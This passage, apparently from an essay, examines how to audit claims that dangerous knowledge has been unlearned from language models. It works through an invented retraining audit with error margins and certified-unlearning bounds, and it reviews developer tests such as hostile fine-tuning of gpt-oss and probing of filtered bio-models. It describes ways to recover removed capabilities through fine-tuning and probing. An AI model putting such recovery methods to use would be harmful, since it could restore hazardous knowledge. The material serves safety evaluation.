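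The following audit is invented, but its design follows Deeb and Roger's method of retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. The auditor has 785 facts about a dangerous topic, split into five groups of 157. The auditor trains the original model, the defended model and a model never previously exposed to the facts on four of the groups, then tests each model on the fifth with multiple-choice questions. The auditor repeats the process once with a different group held back, so each model answers 314 questions.

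The table shows accuracy on V for two possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Original | Defended | Never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 58% | 31% |
| B | 62% | 33% | 31% |

The never-exposed model scores 31% instead of the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because training on T taught it to use cues in the questions. The other two models would have learned the same cues, so the auditor subtracts 31 points from their scores to estimate how much knowledge the defended model kept:

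share kept = (defended − never exposed) / (original − never exposed)

In outcome A, the share is 27/31, or about 87%. The defended and never-exposed models had the same training on T, so nearly all of the defended model's advantage must come from knowledge already in its weights. In outcome B, the share is 2/31, or about 6%. Without the never-exposed model, the auditor would have subtracted 25 points for guessing and estimated that the defended model kept 22%.

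The auditor also has to allow for luck in the choice of questions. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for one model's accuracy is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / 314) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two models is larger, because both scores are uncertain. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, it is about 7.5 points in outcome A and 7.3 in outcome B.

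Outcome A is clear despite this uncertainty, because the defended model's lead of 27 points is far larger than the margin of error. Outcome B is less conclusive. It is consistent with complete removal, but the true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to +9 points, and a lead of 9 points would mean that the defended model had kept about 30% of the knowledge.

Holding back each of the five groups in turn would give 785 answers per model and reduce the margin to about 4.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,200 answers, more than the number of questions in the published version of WMDP. The auditor could narrow the margin somewhat by comparing the models question by question, since they all answer the same ones. But the calculation leaves out differences between training runs, so the auditor should also repeat the training.

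The search for good training settings can also bias the scores. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best of the 36 scores. That score will usually be a little too high, so all three models need the same search.

In outcome B, the auditor should also check how well the defended model learned the facts in T. If it learned few of them, the training may have failed, and the low score on V would be weak evidence of removal. Even if it learned T well, the defence might have hidden each fact separately. Deeb and Roger warn about this weakness of the method. The auditor could test for it by running the same audit on a model whose facts are known to be hidden separately.

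### What a formal guarantee would add

Mathematical proofs could in principle cover attacks that nobody has thought of. The strongest guarantee is exact unlearning, where the updated model is equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models, and "equivalent" means that each possible model is as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining. Retraining from scratch achieves this, but *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) notes that it often takes too much computing.

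Certified unlearning allows a small difference. In simplified form, it requires that for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set how large the difference may be, and both are 0 for exact unlearning.

For example, let S contain every model that reveals a certain fact after a certain attack. If a retrained model would reveal the fact 1% of the time, and ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, the unlearned model would reveal it at most about 1.2% of the time. The inequality holds for every S, so it covers any prompt, edit or fine-tuning run, which is an assurance that no number of failed attacks can provide.

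The known guarantees of deletion don't yet cover large language models, according to *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026). Some systems make deletion provable by splitting training into parts or saving the model at intermediate stages, so that developers can redo only the affected training. Other proofs assume that the training loss has a simple bowl shape, or that each example has a limited effect on the result. Neither kind carries over to a language model whose training adjusts all the weights.

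*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) also shows that a method whose guarantee holds for any starting model can't guarantee good accuracy in fewer steps than retraining would take. If it could, a random network would also reach good accuracy in that many steps, because the guarantee requires the results from all starting models to be almost indistinguishable. Retraining starts from a random network, so it wouldn't need more steps after all. A guarantee that covered only realistic starting models could avoid this problem.

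The effect of unlearning also depends on the order of training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning method to the dataset that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. After unlearning by gradient ascent on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the average log probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 if that dataset came first in training, but by only 2.9 if it came last. The effect on the models' accuracy in school mathematics also varied by more than 20% with the order.

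Yu and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model, gradient ascent drives two models trained in different orders exponentially further apart, so they can't both end up close to the same retrained model. The result applies to methods that use only the forget set, so it doesn't rule out equivalence to a retrained model for RMU or circuit breakers, which also train on a retain set.

Deciding which data to remove is also a problem for dangerous knowledge. Exact and certified unlearning start from a known set of training examples, but a model may have learned a fact about viruses from documents that nobody has identified. Removing the influence of one collection of papers wouldn't guarantee that the model loses what it may have learned elsewhere.

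Even proof that the weights contain no information about the material wouldn't show that the model is slow to relearn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) construct a model that has zero information by two measures but still recovers the capability in one training step (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*). This can happen because models with identical outputs can respond very differently to training.

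Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Its outputs are the same whether both weights are 1 or a is 10 and b is 0.1. But a small training step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second version therefore initially learns about 50 times as fast, even though it contains no more knowledge.

This complicates the ladder's last claim. Retraining speed alone can't show whether the knowledge is gone, because a model may relearn quickly with no knowledge left, or slowly only because it is hard to train. Accuracy on V is better evidence of that, but retraining speed still matters directly to someone deciding whether to publish the weights.

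### Why skills are harder to audit than facts

The invented audit works because knowing the facts in T doesn't help a model work out the facts in V. Skills can't be separated this way, so a model that scores better after retraining may have had the skill all along or may have just learned it through practice.

Yoon and colleagues recommend testing for a skill on tasks that differ from the training examples, such as unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problems. They also recommend checking how much of the skill returns after harmless fine-tuning, and comparing that with the result for a second model retrained without the examples.

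It can be hard to tell why a model failed at a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish the task without a mistake about 60% of the time. If unlearning lowers its accuracy to 70% per step, it will succeed only about 3% of the time, even though it still gets most of the steps right.

Wallace and colleagues saw a related problem when they tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on hacking exercises. Most of its failures came from trouble working independently, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model could therefore raise a low score without changing the model's knowledge of hacking.

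The number of attempts also matters, because an audit that allows one attempt doesn't measure what a model can do in hundreds. Wallace and colleagues estimated from measured success rates that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed on a live system.

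Good tests of practical skill take a lot of expert work to build. For one biology test, OpenAI had experts with doctorates write down laboratory procedures that they had used and that weren't online. The experts then wrote questions about what would happen if someone did a step wrong. After quality checks, 52 procedures remained, with three questions each, and 12 experts answered some of the questions to give a human score for comparison. These questions measure whether a model can work out what went wrong, which WMDP's four-choice questions mostly don't.

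The September 2026 survey describes ToolDelete, a method that removes a model's ability to use chosen software tools. When researchers used it to delete a fifth of the tools, the model's score on tasks that needed them fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools stayed at about 73. This shows that unlearning can target a skill fairly precisely. But the survey counts the evidence that the skill is hard to recover as only partial, because it came from a test for inferring what was in the training data, not from an attempt to restore the skill.

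### What developers and official evaluators publish

The tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 are the most demanding that a developer has described for an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues went well beyond fine-tuning the model on unrelated material, and even trained it on WMDP's own biology and chemistry questions. They then ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. With web browsing, the fine-tuned model did about as well on average as OpenAI's closed model o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model.

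These tests estimated how dangerous an attacker could make the model, not whether OpenAI had removed anything. They included no comparison with a model that had never been exposed to the dangerous material, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the documents filtered out of the training data might have produced a more capable model. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. Such tests can be more useful than a test of removal for deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker can use the knowledge whether it was already in the weights or came from the fine-tuning.

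Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) identifies no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) describes such tests as a necessary step. It also recommends that auditors have full access to the weights and test other changes, including activation edits, pruning, rounding and merging with other models.

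In April 2026, SecureBio, an outside tester, had a week to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, a closed model, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. The model beat all the expert scores on tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. Testing with the filter off gives a much better estimate of what the model knows than testing the finished product. But it doesn't involve retraining the model, so a low score would not have ruled out hidden knowledge.

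In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's general approach, which combines alignment training, isolated test environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. A developer who relies on these measures to control access to a dangerous capability has to show that they work, but doesn't have to prove that the model lacks the capability.

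The claim that data filtering kept dangerous knowledge out of a model also needs outside testing. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes tests of biological models such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA instead of text. Although the developers had filtered out data on dangerous pathogens, the testers could still recover harmful knowledge through fine-tuning and probing.

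The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has contributed to research on how to test models, including the experiments by Che and colleagues and the critique by Feng and colleagues. These studies are not audits of particular commercial releases.

The September 2026 survey proposes a broader standard with six kinds of evidence:

- Efficacy, meaning how much of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour remains.
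- Specificity, whether unrelated knowledge and behaviour stay the same.
- Utility, how well the model keeps the abilities it should have.
- Robustness, how well the removal withstands attempts at recovery.
- Persistence, whether it lasts through later updates and use.
- Completeness, whether the tests cover every place the information could survive, such as an agent's stored memory.

Developers would set a limit for each measurement before testing. To pass, a system has to stay within those limits on every listed route to the information, under every listed kind of attack and at every scheduled time. If a test is missing, the claim that the capability has been removed is unsupported, and developers can't pass by dropping a failed component from the audit.

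The survey's standard is broader than the ladder, which mainly tests efficacy and robustness. A model could pass every test on the ladder and still lose too much harmless knowledge, or regain the dangerous material through a later update. But the survey lets auditors choose the attacks, and a model could easily pass a weak set. The ladder is more specific about which attacks to include and about comparing the result with a model that never learned the material.

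Published tests of RMU meet neither standard. The survey finds no test of completeness in the work that introduced RMU, and only limited evidence of persistence in its fine-tuning experiment. RMU's low WMDP scores support a claim about ordinary questions, but the token search on two questions was too small and too poorly adapted to RMU to support the next claim on the ladder.
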